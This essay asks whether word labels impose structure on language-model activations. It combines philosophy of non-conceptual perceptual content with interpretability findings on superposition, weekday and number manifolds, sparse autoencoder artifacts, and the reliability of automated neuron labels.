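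Heinrich Klüver's monkeys illustrate the opposite danger. They learned to choose the larger of two rectangles, and kept doing so when the sizes changed, but found it extremely difficult to learn to choose the middle-sized one of three. Dretske supposes for the sake of argument that they couldn't learn this at all. They would still see that the first rectangle was larger than the second and the second larger than the third, so their experience would contain the information about which was intermediate in size. A probe trained on activity in their visual system could presumably extract that information. A description based on the probe would then suggest that the monkeys draw a distinction that they cannot act on.

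### Two meanings of "non-conceptual"

Heck points out that the fineness-of-grain argument shows only that the *state view* is true, which says that a person can be in a perceptual state without having the concepts needed to specify its content. It doesn't establish the *content view*, which says that perceptual states and beliefs have different kinds of content. Someone can see red 27 without having a concept of it, but it doesn't follow that her experience has a different kind of content from a colour expert's belief that "this is red 27".

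Only the content view could support the charge that a description imposes structure on what is perceived. If only the state view is true, the perceiver lacks a concept that someone else may have, and a describer who has that concept can state the content in full. If the describer lacks it too, she will leave something out or use a concept that is too broad.

Heck's own argument for the content view starts from the claim that dividing beliefs into concepts is justified because it explains what the beliefs do. Someone who can think that her laptop is grey and that her car is fast can normally also think that her car is grey. Evans called this the *generality constraint*. The natural explanation is that she has separate abilities to think of the car and to think of something as grey, and can combine them freely. These separate abilities also explain why the beliefs that her laptop is grey and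 that her car is grey interact in the same way with a desire for grey things.

Psychologists have evidence that people find their way around with an internal representation that works much like a paper map. One could try to express the whole content of such a map as a list of statements, for example that the museum is north of the river and the station is west of the museum, but many lists in different orders would do equally well, and nothing in the map would correspond to the choice between them. The structure of the list would be, in Heck's phrase, "explanatorily idle". People also can't combine maps as they combine statements, since no map represents only that the museum is *not* north of the river. And moving the museum's marker changes its relations to many other places at once, whereas one item on a list can be revised without changing the rest. Heck thinks visual experience resembles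 a map in these respects, and concludes that its content isn't conceptual.

The idea of an idle division is very close to that of imposed structure in activations. But Heck's conclusion is about the kind of content a map has, and a sentence such as "The museum is north of the river" can still describe the map accurately, even though the map doesn't contain that fact as a separate item. Heck also acknowledges that much remains for psychologists to find out. Some of the examples meant to show that vision violates the generality constraint are hypothetical, such as a creature that can see which of two objects is closer only when they are near each other in its visual field.

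Several philosophers doubt that one can hold the state view without the content view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, José Luis Bermúdez argues that the state view can't explain well why beliefs require concepts and perceptions don't, unless their contents differ in kind. Toribio, in *Compositionality, Iconicity, and Perceptual Nonconceptualism*, defends Heck's inference from the structure of a representation to the kind of content it has, and accuses those who object to it of a "state/content error error". If Bermúdez and Toribio are right, fineness of grain might lead to the content view after all. That would support premise 2 less than one might expect, because a difference in kind doesn't make a content impossible to describe.

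Peacocke holds that whatever an indicative sentence expresses is conceptual, so no sentence can have the same content as a non-conceptual experience. But a sentence can still *refer* to that content. A person can ask whether something's looking "that way" is a good reason to judge that it is square, and thereby think about a way of seeing that isn't itself a concept. Peacocke also describes such content in ordinary words. He suggests that to see a figure as a diamond is to see it as symmetrical about the lines that bisect its angles, and to see it as a square is to see it as symmetrical about the lines that bisect its sides. Someone can see this difference without knowing what a bisector is. Tim Crane likewise describes the waterfall illusion in English, as an experience in which something seems both to move and to stay still, though he argues that the experience has no conceptual content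 because conceptual content has to be consistent.

### From perceivers to networks

Evans, McDowell, Peacocke, Heck and Kelly were writing about people and other animals, so applying their arguments to language models takes some extrapolation. In 1990, Adrian Cussins explicitly connected non-conceptual content to neural networks. He explained the non-conceptual content of experience in terms of abilities, and argued that a connectionist architecture (a neural network) naturally complemented this account at the level below conscious experience. This claim is about what might underlie human experience, so it leaves open what any particular activation in a language model represents.

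Dretske's distinction between analog and digital form needs the least adjustment to apply to neural networks, since he defined it for signals and states in general and illustrated it with a speedometer. If an activation encodes both that a city is in Texas and that the city is Dallas, it carries the first piece of information in analog form. The description "a city in Texas" gives that information but omits which city it is. Whether the omission matters depends on what the description is for.

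The fineness-of-grain argument applies to neural networks if later layers responding differently to two activations is the counterpart of a person seeing that two chips differ. A description that fits both activations then leaves out a difference that the network uses, as "Texas" did for the two readings in the Dallas prompt. This version of the argument does not require the network to be conscious or to have concepts.

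Kelly's objection from memory largely does not apply to activations. A researcher can save an activation and compare it number by number with another one years later, so "that activation" easily passes a test of re-identification. But like "that shade" in a letter, the phrase does not inform a reader who lacks the thing it refers to. Even a reader who has the file, and so has the activation itself, still needs a description to understand it.

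Other parts of the debate need premises that are much harder to defend for a network. Peacocke's ways of perceiving help to determine what an experience is like for the person who has it. Heck relies on introspection to report that a small patch of wall looks uniform in colour, while vision doesn't seem to represent whether the whole wall is. Applying either point directly to a network requires assuming that it has experiences. McDowell's argument requires a subject who holds beliefs for reasons, and it isn't obvious that the activation at layer 15 gives any subject a reason for a belief. Heck notes that conceptualists can accept non-conceptual content in states below the level of conscious experience, so even if McDowell is right, it remains open whether activations have conceptual content.

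Heck's question about the sky and the sea can be investigated in a network without introspection. Researchers can look for a component shared by the activations for different blue things, then change it to see whether later layers use it. The swap of "Texas" for "California" in the Dallas prompt was a test of this kind. It changed the answer, so the distinction between a city and its state affects the computation at that point. An internal state that varied smoothly around a circle, as some in real models appear to, would need a different description.

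## Whether activations are organised by discrete concepts

The first premise of the argument from structure is that activations do not divide into discrete, word-like concepts. This could mean that an activation isn't a sum of separate components, each with its own meaning, or that activations don't fall into separate categories with sharp borders. A network might have one kind of division without the other. For example, paint mixed from three pigments has separate components, although its colour can vary smoothly, and a coin on a table shows either heads or tails, although neither is a component of the coin.

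### Components that overlap

The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that activations have separate components. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) splits the hypothesis into two claims, that each feature is a single direction in activation space and that an activation is a sum of a few active features.

$$h = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m$$

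Each $d_i$ is a direction of length 1, and $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. For nearly all features, $z_i$ is zero. If the hypothesis is right, an activation is much like a list of words with a number beside each, and premise 1 is false as a claim about components.

An activation of 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and researchers commonly assume that models represent many more features than that. *Superposition* is the idea that models fit the extra features in by letting their directions overlap. The simplest example has three features in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart:

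$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

To read a feature's strength from an activation, take the dot product with its direction and replace negative results with zero.

| Active features (strength 1) | Activation | Dot products | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

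A single active feature is read perfectly. When two are active, both are read at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out completely. So superposition works only if few features are active at once. The activation (0.5, 0.87) alone also doesn't show whether it contains features 1 and 2 or a fourth feature whose direction is at 60 degrees. Telling which requires looking at many other activations and at what later layers do with this one.

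Overlaps can be much smaller in a larger space. The dot product of two random directions in 4,096 dimensions is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$, so one active feature barely changes the reading of another. A hundred features active at full strength would change that reading by about $\sqrt{100} \times 0.016 = 0.16$, which a network would have to correct.

If both ideas are right, activations have concept-like components, but nobody can read them off without further assumptions about what the components are like.

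### What steering can show

The best-known evidence for such components is a feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. According to Beckmann and Queloz's *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the feature responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages, to descriptions such as "the coloured bridge in SF", and to pictures. Its strongest activations occur only when the bridge is present, which counts against broader labels such as "bridge" or "famous landmark". When Anthropic increased the feature's activation, Claude steered every conversation back to the bridge, answering "The Golden Gate Bridge itself" when asked for the most calorific food at McDonald's.

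The label correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the activation along this direction, but a label for a mixture of two directions can pass the same test. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) steered Gemma-2-9B along a direction for low wealth, a direction for female gender, and a combination of the two. The combination produced text that was about poverty and feminine in style. The label "poor women" would predict the combined direction's effects quite well, even though the experimenters made that direction by adding the other two. They conclude that interpretable steering alone doesn't establish that a direction is one of the model's features.

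The components also needn't match human concepts. Beckmann and Queloz point out that a model learns to distinguish two kinds of input if the distinction improves its predictions, and that people may have no concept for some of these distinctions.

### Flat regions and sudden changes

If activations fall into categories, then changing one activation gradually into another should have little effect for most of the way and then a sudden effect. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, tested this by blending the activations of two prompts. Let $A$ and $B$ be the activations at the last token after the first layer, and let $F$ stand for the rest of the network. For a blend with a proportion $\alpha$ of $B$, the change in the output is

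$$d(\alpha) = \|F(A) - F(A + \alpha(B-A))\|_2$$

Janiak and colleagues gradually changed a model's activations from those produced by one prompt to those produced by another. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". In Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. They call the parts where the output hardly changes *stable regions*. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. Networks with random weights showed almost no jumps, so models learn these regions.

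Stable regions don't match words neatly. When the prompts ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the small model's output changed at a nearly constant rate from one to the other, with no sudden shift to match the distinction between the two words. Janiak and colleagues suspect that larger models draw finer distinctions, because similar and dissimilar prompts behaved more alike in them. The regions also correspond to the model's next-word predictions ("quiet" after "very", "a" after "in"), so a border between two regions may reflect a difference in grammar more than in topic.

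Superposition would give networks a reason to have these flat regions. A network that computes with overlapping features has to suppress the small disturbances between them, and theory predicts that it will suppress pushes along real feature directions less than pushes along others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this by pushing activations along two labelled directions and along mixtures of them, and recording how large a push it took to leave the flat region. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the sizes needed along the two labelled directions, and $s$ the size needed along a mixture at angle $\varphi$ between them. They fitted the exponent $p$ in

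$$\left(\frac{s\cos\varphi}{s_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{s\sin\varphi}{s_2}\right)^p = 1$$

If $p = 2$, any other pair of directions in the same plane would describe the network's responses as well as the labelled pair does. A larger $p$ means that the network is especially sensitive to the labelled directions. For directions from matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", $p$ was about 2.3 across six models. SAE directions, tested in one model, scored lower but still above 2, and random directions scored about 2.

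This is some of the most direct evidence that certain labelled directions are special within the network itself, but the effect is small. If the two directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture needs a push $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$ times as large as either one alone. For $p = 2.3$, that is only about 5% larger. If the network responded only to the stronger component, the push would have to be 41% larger.

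Real activations also seem to be organised in some way that a plausible list of features doesn't reproduce. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes artificial activations that combine SAE features in realistic proportions but lack the flat regions found around real activations. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) likewise reports that later layers push groups of real activations apart, while artificial ones generally stay together.

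### Circles and helices

Engels and colleagues doubt the hypothesis's claim that every feature is a single direction. They call a feature with several dimensions *reducible* if one can rotate and shift it so that it splits into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of the former, and breeds of dog an example of the latter. Some features don't split either way. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, activations for the days of the week lie around a circle in calendar order, and so do those for the months. If Monday is day 0, day $k$ has the coordinates

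$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

which puts Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). Neither coordinate has a meaning of its own, because one could rotate the circle and get different coordinates for the same days. "Tuesday" names a position on the circle and not a separate ingredient of the activation.

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circle by asking Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. They replaced the circle coordinates at the day's token with those of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation with the other day's.

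Engels and colleagues still treat an activation as a sum of a few features, but some of these features have two or more dimensions. A description can easily give the value of such a feature, since "the day is Tuesday" works in the same way as "the temperature is 17.3 °C". A list that treats each of the seven days as an independent item would misrepresent the feature. It is unclear how common such features are, and Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few that they could interpret.

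Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a generalised helix, a more elaborate shape that combines a line with circles. On a circle that repeats every ten, 3 and 13 are in the same place, but they are at different points on the line. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add two numbers by rotating the helices.

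*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by ordinary addition rather than by moving six places round a circle of months. It adds six to eight, gets 14, and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from the months question into a plain addition prompt, the model tended to output 14, and never a month. The same 28 neurons in layer 18 do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers. The answer's circular structure appears reliably only in layers 22 to 25, after the model has worked out the sum.

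Editing the circle that represents the month may change which month a model starts from, even if the model doesn't use the circle to do the addition. "The model counts round the calendar" would then be a natural way to describe the geometry, but it would misdescribe the computation. The accurate description, "it adds 6 to 8 and converts the result", is just as easy to state.

Some networks seem to turn smooth quantities into sharp decisions, like Dretske's speedometer with its four tones. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a curved *manifold*, a smooth shape with few dimensions. Attention then twists the manifold to estimate the distance to the end of the line, and the model arranges its estimates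 so that a flat boundary separates "break" from "don't break". The the phrase "break the line now" describes this decision well, although a few discrete lengths would be a poor description of the character count.

### Seven days without anything between them

A smooth circle can be drawn through seven points, but the network may not use the points in between. Engels and colleagues noticed that activations for the days of the week cluster at the corners of a heptagon. They still took the circle to be continuous in Mistral 7B, because "very early on Tuesday" moved the activation slightly towards Monday and "very late" moved it towards Wednesday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) also reports a close correspondence between distances along such manifolds and distances between a model's outputs.

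Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, challenge the view that activations for the days of the week form a continuous ring. They fitted a smooth ring through the seven days' average activations in Llama-3.1-8B and moved an activation round it in equal steps at layer 2. Later layers responded little to movement near each day and strongly to movement between days, so the output changed in jumps. When they moved the activation at layer 28, near the end of the network, the output changed smoothly. They argue that this is why the ring looked continuous in earlier experiments with late layers.

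They also tested whether the points between days represent anything. Time of day, the obvious candidate, moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of a train's departure time by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A push of the same size in a direction outside the plane of the ring made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

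When the day was uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved towards the centre of the ring along one day's spoke as the odds became more even, rather than to a point between Monday and Tuesday. In ordinary web text, activations for each day were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from contexts that shifted all seven days together. Once Gupta and colleagues subtracted that shift, seven clusters remained.

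These tests are strong evidence that the weekday states are discrete, though the evidence from sensitivity is weaker than the evidence about time and uncertainty. Part of the step pattern disappeared when Gupta and colleagues excluded the names of the seven days from the output. They also caution that researchers don't yet know whether low sensitivity reliably identifies the activations a network normally has. Weekdays are themselves discrete, so the result may not extend to continuous quantities such as temperature.

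For this one component, "Tuesday" is a better description than "0.3 of the way from Tuesday to Wednesday", because the component has borders and a smooth curve adds intermediate values that it lacks. Geometric descriptions can therefore impose structure too, which is the same objection that the argument from structure makes to using words for something smooth.

### How many features are there?

In *feature splitting*, a larger sparse autoencoder has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature. This can happen even if the network has no parts that correspond to the narrow features.

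Suppose that a component is a perfectly smooth circle and that an SAE can use only one entry at a time to rebuild a point on it. With $n$ evenly spaced directions, the worst-placed point is $180/n$ degrees from the nearest one, and the rebuild misses a fraction

$$\sin\left(\frac{180^\circ}{n}\right)$$

of its length. With 8 directions, that is 38%, and with 32 it is 10%. An SAE with room for 32 directions would therefore give 32 features where a smaller one gave 8, although the circle hasn't changed. If the circle stood for hue, each feature might get a sensible label, such as "bluish green".

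*Feature absorption* is a different problem, in which a general feature stays off because a more specific one already represents the same information. Suppose that the activation for "Dallas" is the sum of a "Texas" direction $t$ and a "this particular city" direction $c$, at right angles and each of length 1. An SAE could reconstruct it with two entries of strength 1, for a sparsity penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$. It could also reconstruct it equally well with a single "Dallas" entry, with direction $(t + c)/\sqrt{2}$ and strength $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of only about 1.41. Training therefore favours leaving the "Texas" feature off when the text mentions Dallas. Someone who relied on the "Texas" feature would conclude that the network doesn't represent Texas there, even though the activation in this example includes the "Texas" direction.

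In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find a complete list of features that cannot be broken down further. They trained a second SAE on the directions that a first SAE had learned, and found that many of these directions split into combinations of features from a smaller SAE. They also found that individual SAEs leave features out. They recommend either looking for the basic units in some other way or choosing the size of the SAE to suit the task. The second option fits the view of Williams and colleagues that one can divide a network at several useful levels.

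Smooth shapes in the activations may partly explain why SAE features are hard to interpret and differ between training runs. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curved arrangements for age, temperature and colour in Llama-3.1-8B. An SAE could represent such a curve compactly, with a small group of features that are always active together, or tile it, with each feature covering a short stretch. In practice, SAEs mix the two, and the resulting features are redundant and hard to interpret one by one. Because many different tilings fit the same curve, two training runs can give different features without either being wrong about the activations. Bhalla and colleagues warn that inspecting each feature's direction separately may reveal no meaning or a spurious one.

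The heater's "cool" band would be such a spurious meaning. An SAE that divided a smooth range of temperatures into bands might have a feature that switches on between 10 and 16 °C. The label "cool" would describe that feature accurately, but the border at 16 °C would come from the SAE rather than the network. An SAE can therefore impose structure before anyone describes its features in words.

### Assumptions built into the tool

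An SAE assumes sparsity, and its encoder also determines what shape of concept it can pick out. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out where in activation space each entry of an SAE can be active, and therefore what a concept must be like for one entry to respond only to it.

| SAE design | Where an entry is active | What concepts have to be like |
|---|---|---|
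| ReLU and JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary can separate each one from the others |
| TopK | In wedges that spread out from the centre | They differ in angle and all have the same number of dimensions |
| SpaDE | Near a point that the SAE has learned | They lie at a distance from one another |

TopK is a design that allows the same number of active entries for every input. SpaDE is Hindupur and colleagues' own design.

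The first tests of the designs used artificial clusters of points in two dimensions, with known right answers. Some clusters lay near the centre with others around them, so no flat boundary could separate them from the rest. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had an F1 score of 1 on an outer cluster (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect), but never got above 0.5 on an inner one. SpaDE scored 1 on both. In another test, the clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions, and TopK rebuilt each one well only when it could use more entries than the cluster had dimensions.

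The differences persisted on activations from real networks. In an image model, SpaDE's best features matched single classes of picture more closely than the other designs' did. But SpaDE also makes an assumption of its own, and it sometimes split one cluster into two. Hindupur and colleagues don't claim that it is the best design for every purpose. The clusters in the artificial tests also suit a distance-based design like SpaDE, so the tests are stronger evidence that the choice of tool matters than of which tool to use.

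An SAE's success at rebuilding activations doesn't show whether the network itself divides them the way the SAE does. In the Dallas example, two different sets of entries rebuilt the activation perfectly. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that an SAE's encoder in effect sorts activations into a preset number of clusters. It is still unclear how much of the resulting structure was already in the model.

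### More than one format

Premise 1 may be true of some representations in a network and false of others. Mallory's *Formats of representation in large language models* proposes that transformers use several kinds of representation at once. Some are *nominal*, meaning that the relations between the symbols don't match any relations between the things they stand for. For example, some tokenizers assign numbers to words, and the words numbered 500 and 501 may be unrelated. Other representations are *analogue*, meaning that their arrangement mirrors an arrangement in the world, as the positions of the weekdays mirror the calendar.

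Mallory calls a representation *structural* only if the network performs operations that depend on how its vectors are arranged. Attention can meet this condition because it computes dot products, which depend on how vectors are related. Extra dimensions of variation don't count if no operation is sensitive to them.

By this standard, the months in Llama-3.1-8B have an analogue arrangement, but the addition in layer 18 doesn't use it. The positions between weekdays also appear to be unused. The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku is structural, because attention uses the curve to work out how much room is left. A sentence that mentions smooth variation would therefore suit the character count, while a single word would be enough for the weekday. Knowing only that each set of activations forms a neat curve wouldn't be enough to choose between these descriptions.

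### Testing a border

A border belongs to the network if crossing it makes a difference to later processing that an equal step elsewhere does not. Suppose a label says that a category ends at a certain point. A researcher can move an activation across that point at an early layer, measure the change in a later layer, and compare it with the change from an equal step inside the category:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{later change from a step across the border}}{\text{later change from an equal step inside the category}}$$

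A ratio near 1 means nothing special happens at the border, as with the heater at 16 °C. A ratio well above 1 is evidence for a real border where the label puts it, provided the change is steepest there. If the change were steepest at 12 °C, the network would have a border, but the label "cool" would put it in the wrong place.

The result should also hold across different prompts and directions of movement, because a single path may cross something unrelated. Natural inputs should cluster on both sides of each step, with few in between. The steps should remain when the experimenter excludes the category's own name from the output. Otherwise, the test may detect only the point where one word becomes more likely than another. The choice of path should not depend on the borders of an SAE's features, because those borders are part of what the experiment is testing.

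The weekday states in Llama-3.1-8B pass most of this test, although the steps shrink when the names of the days are excluded. "Mist" and "dust" in Qwen2-0.5B fail at the first stage. Colour and temperature remain uncertain. Bhalla and colleagues found that steering between colours or between temperatures changed the model's output smoothly, which suggests that the network has no sharp boundaries corresponding to names such as "blue" and "warm". However, the weekdays also looked smooth until Gupta and colleagues intervened at layer 2, and Gupta and colleagues leave the same experiment on colour to future work.

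## Naming a single neuron or feature

The label for a single neuron or feature is usually a phrase that a person or a language model writes after looking at the inputs that activate it most. Researchers then use the phrase to predict the neuron or feature's activity on new inputs and score the predictions.

A label of this kind is a claim about when the unit is active. It adds something if it predicts activity that doesn't occur, and omits something if the unit is also active on inputs that the label doesn't cover.

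### A neuron for water

Scoring is easiest to follow in a network that looks at pictures. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, studied a network that recognises scenes, using photographs in which people had marked the pixels that show water, a river, something blue and so on. For each neuron, they found the 0.5% of pixels where it was most active. Let $M$ be that area and $C$ the area that fits a phrase. Their score is the *intersection over union* (IoU):

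$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap C|}{|M \cup C|}$$

The intersection-over-union score is 1 if the image areas where a neuron is active coincide with the areas labelled with a concept, and 0 if they don't overlap. For neuron 483, "water" scores 0.14. Mu and Andreas then searched combinations of concepts joined with AND, OR and NOT, and found "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", which scores 0.16.

So of all the pixels in either area, only 16% are in both. This doesn't mean that the phrase is 16% true. Let $p$ be the share of the neuron's area that fits the phrase, and $r$ the share of the phrase's area where the neuron is active. Then

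$$\text{IoU} = \frac{1}{1/p + 1/r - 1}$$

and very different neurons can score 0.16.

| $p$ | $r$ | What the neuron would be doing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16% | Responding only to water that isn't blue, but to little of it |
| 28% | 28% | Responding to some of it, and more often to other things |
| 16% | 100% | Responding to all of it, and far more often to other things |

The phrase would describe the first neuron's strongest responses well and the third neuron's badly. The cut-off alone could produce the first case. If 3% of pixels showed water that isn't blue, a neuron's area of 0.5% could cover at most a sixth of them, so even a perfect detector of such water couldn't score above 0.17. A score of 0.16 is also good for this network, where the average score was 0.059 for a neuron's best single concept and 0.099 for its best formula of up to ten concepts.

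The formula may also impose structure that the network lacks. It picks out a set of pixels, and a high score wouldn't show that the network has separate parts for "water", "river" and "blue", or that it subtracts one from the others.

A label can also name something that often accompanies the true cause. The best short formula for one neuron was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", but Mu and Andreas think this neuron detects vertical rails, which the photographs' annotations had no category for. Telling a cause from something that accompanies it requires inputs where only one of them changes. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, built pairs of artificial images that differ in only one attribute. If a feature's label names that attribute, the feature's activation should change between the two images. They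 found that SAEs with more features can do worse on this test and recommend a moderate number.

### Patterns that change with the dataset

Even when many strongly activating inputs share an obvious pattern, the pattern may come from the choice of inputs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched for the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early Google language model. Among questions from the website Quora, the top ones were about what songs mean. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described events and opened with a date. In novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

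To find out how common this is, two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were the most activating ones or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and in 14% of the sets of random sentences. A neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average across four datasets. Random directions in activation space gave similar results to neurons, with patterns in 82% of sets. This is less surprising given that the "neurons" here are coordinates of the layer's output vector, which needn't mean anything individually.

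Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to annotators' mistakes and partly to the geometry of BERT's activation space. Each dataset occupies its own region of that space, and sentences with similar activations tend to be alike. The sentences in a dataset that lie furthest along any direction are therefore likely to resemble one another. They also found some directions that track word frequency in more than one dataset, so not every pattern is an illusion. Checking a label on a second dataset is an easy way to tell whether the pattern it describes is illusory.

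Looking only at a unit's strongest activations also hides how it responds to other inputs. Suppose a neuron's activation is 9 for "furious", 5 for "annoyed" and 2 for "a little put out". It looks like a fury detector with a cut-off at 6 and a displeasure detector with a cut-off at 0. Neither label conveys that the response is graded. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) gives each range of a neuron's activation its own formula. This recovers much of the omitted detail, but it divides a smooth response into separate ranges.

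### GPT-4 explains GPT-2

People can't inspect hundreds of thousands of neurons by hand, so Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the procedure. The researchers ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, they showed GPT-4 the 20 texts that activated it most, along with the activation at each token, and GPT-4 wrote a short label. Given only this label and a text, a second instance of GPT-4 estimated the neuron's activation at each token. The label's score was the correlation between the estimates and the real activations.

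OpenAI reported that over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but that the vast majority scored poorly. The average in layer 10 was 0.147, even when the test included the texts that activated each neuron most strongly. When the researchers instead used directions in that layer, adjusting them until their labels scored well, the average rose to 0.718. Directions may well be better units than neurons, but this result doesn't show that the network uses these ones, because the researchers chose them for their scores.

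Labels with high scores can still be inaccurate. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) sampled 300 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fit each label, and they searched a large corpus for other words that activated the neuron. On average, a neuron responded to 64% of the words that fit its label, and 50% of the words it responded to fit the label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to a mention of Wednesday but not to a mention of Thursday. Across the 300 labels, OpenAI's score barely correlated with accuracy (−0.1), although the scores all lay in a narrow range, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

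Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong label can score so well. OpenAI's score used ten texts, of which five were the neuron's strongest and five were random. Suppose that a neuron responds only to "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The label fails only on a text that mentions 2001. If one text in a thousand does, the chance that any of the five random texts exposes the mistake is

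$$1 - 0.999^5 \approx 0.5\%$$

The label would therefore look perfect about 199 times out of 200.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labels identify neurons that the network uses. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is". If some neurons carry the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by label had about as much effect as random neurons, though labels about numbers did somewhat better. Neurons chosen because their activity tracked the relevant words had far more effect, so some neurons did matter, but choosing by label missed them. No single neuron changed the answer on its own, so even a correct label for one neuron may reveal little about the model's behaviour.

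Bills and colleagues had proposed a causal test of their own, which replaces a neuron's activations with the ones that GPT-4 predicts from the label. If $D_{\text{label}}$ is the resulting change in the model's output and $D_{\text{mean}}$ is the change from replacing the activations with their average, the score is

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{label}}}{D_{\text{mean}}}$$

A perfect label scores 1, and a label that does no better than the average scores 0. The test took a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly relied on correlation, which they had found a reasonable substitute.

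Some of the problem is that English is ambiguous. More than 30% of the labels contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether olive oil is among "mentions of pizza and related food items". Another label, "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s", doesn't specify whether 1995 should activate the neuron. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium. Exact language makes errors easier to measure but doesn't remove them, since Mu and Andreas's formulas are already exact and most of them fit their neurons loosely.

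### More labels and harder tests

One phrase can't describe a neuron that has several unrelated roles, and Mu and Andreas judged that 31% of the 128 neurons they inspected had such roles. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that gives each unit five labels. The method samples 1,000 texts from the 1% that activate the unit most, sorts them into five groups by meaning, and has a language model label each group. One neuron in GPT-2 XL that OpenAI had marked as possibly having a single meaning got labels about quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

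Kopf and colleagues score a label by generating new texts that fit it. They then calculate the AUC, which is the chance that the unit is more active on one of these texts than on an unrelated one.

| Labels for GPT-2 XL neurons | AUC |
|---|---|
| The single label from Bills and colleagues | 0.64 |
| PRISM, average of five labels | 0.65 |
| PRISM, best of five labels | 0.85 |
| Labels taken from other neurons, average of five | 0.52 |
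| Labels taken from other neurons, best of five | 0.65 |

The jump from 0.64 to 0.85 overstates the improvement, because choosing the best of five labels after scoring them lifts even irrelevant labels to 0.65. PRISM's labels beat the irrelevant ones in both comparisons, so it does find real patterns, but its average label is no better than the older method's single label. On SAE features from two other models, even the best of five reached only 0.57 and 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. PRISM also always makes five groups, so getting five labels doesn't show that a unit has five roles. Kopf and colleagues treat labels with similar meanings as a sign that the unit has only one role.

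Other recent procedures change the examples. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows the labelling model texts from several levels of activation, including none, and then tests whether a model can use the label to sort new texts into those levels, rather than only into active and inactive. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes near misses in its test, meaning texts where the feature is inactive but a feature with a similar direction is active. Near misses could reveal a problem with a label like "the years 2000 and 2001", which random texts almost never do.

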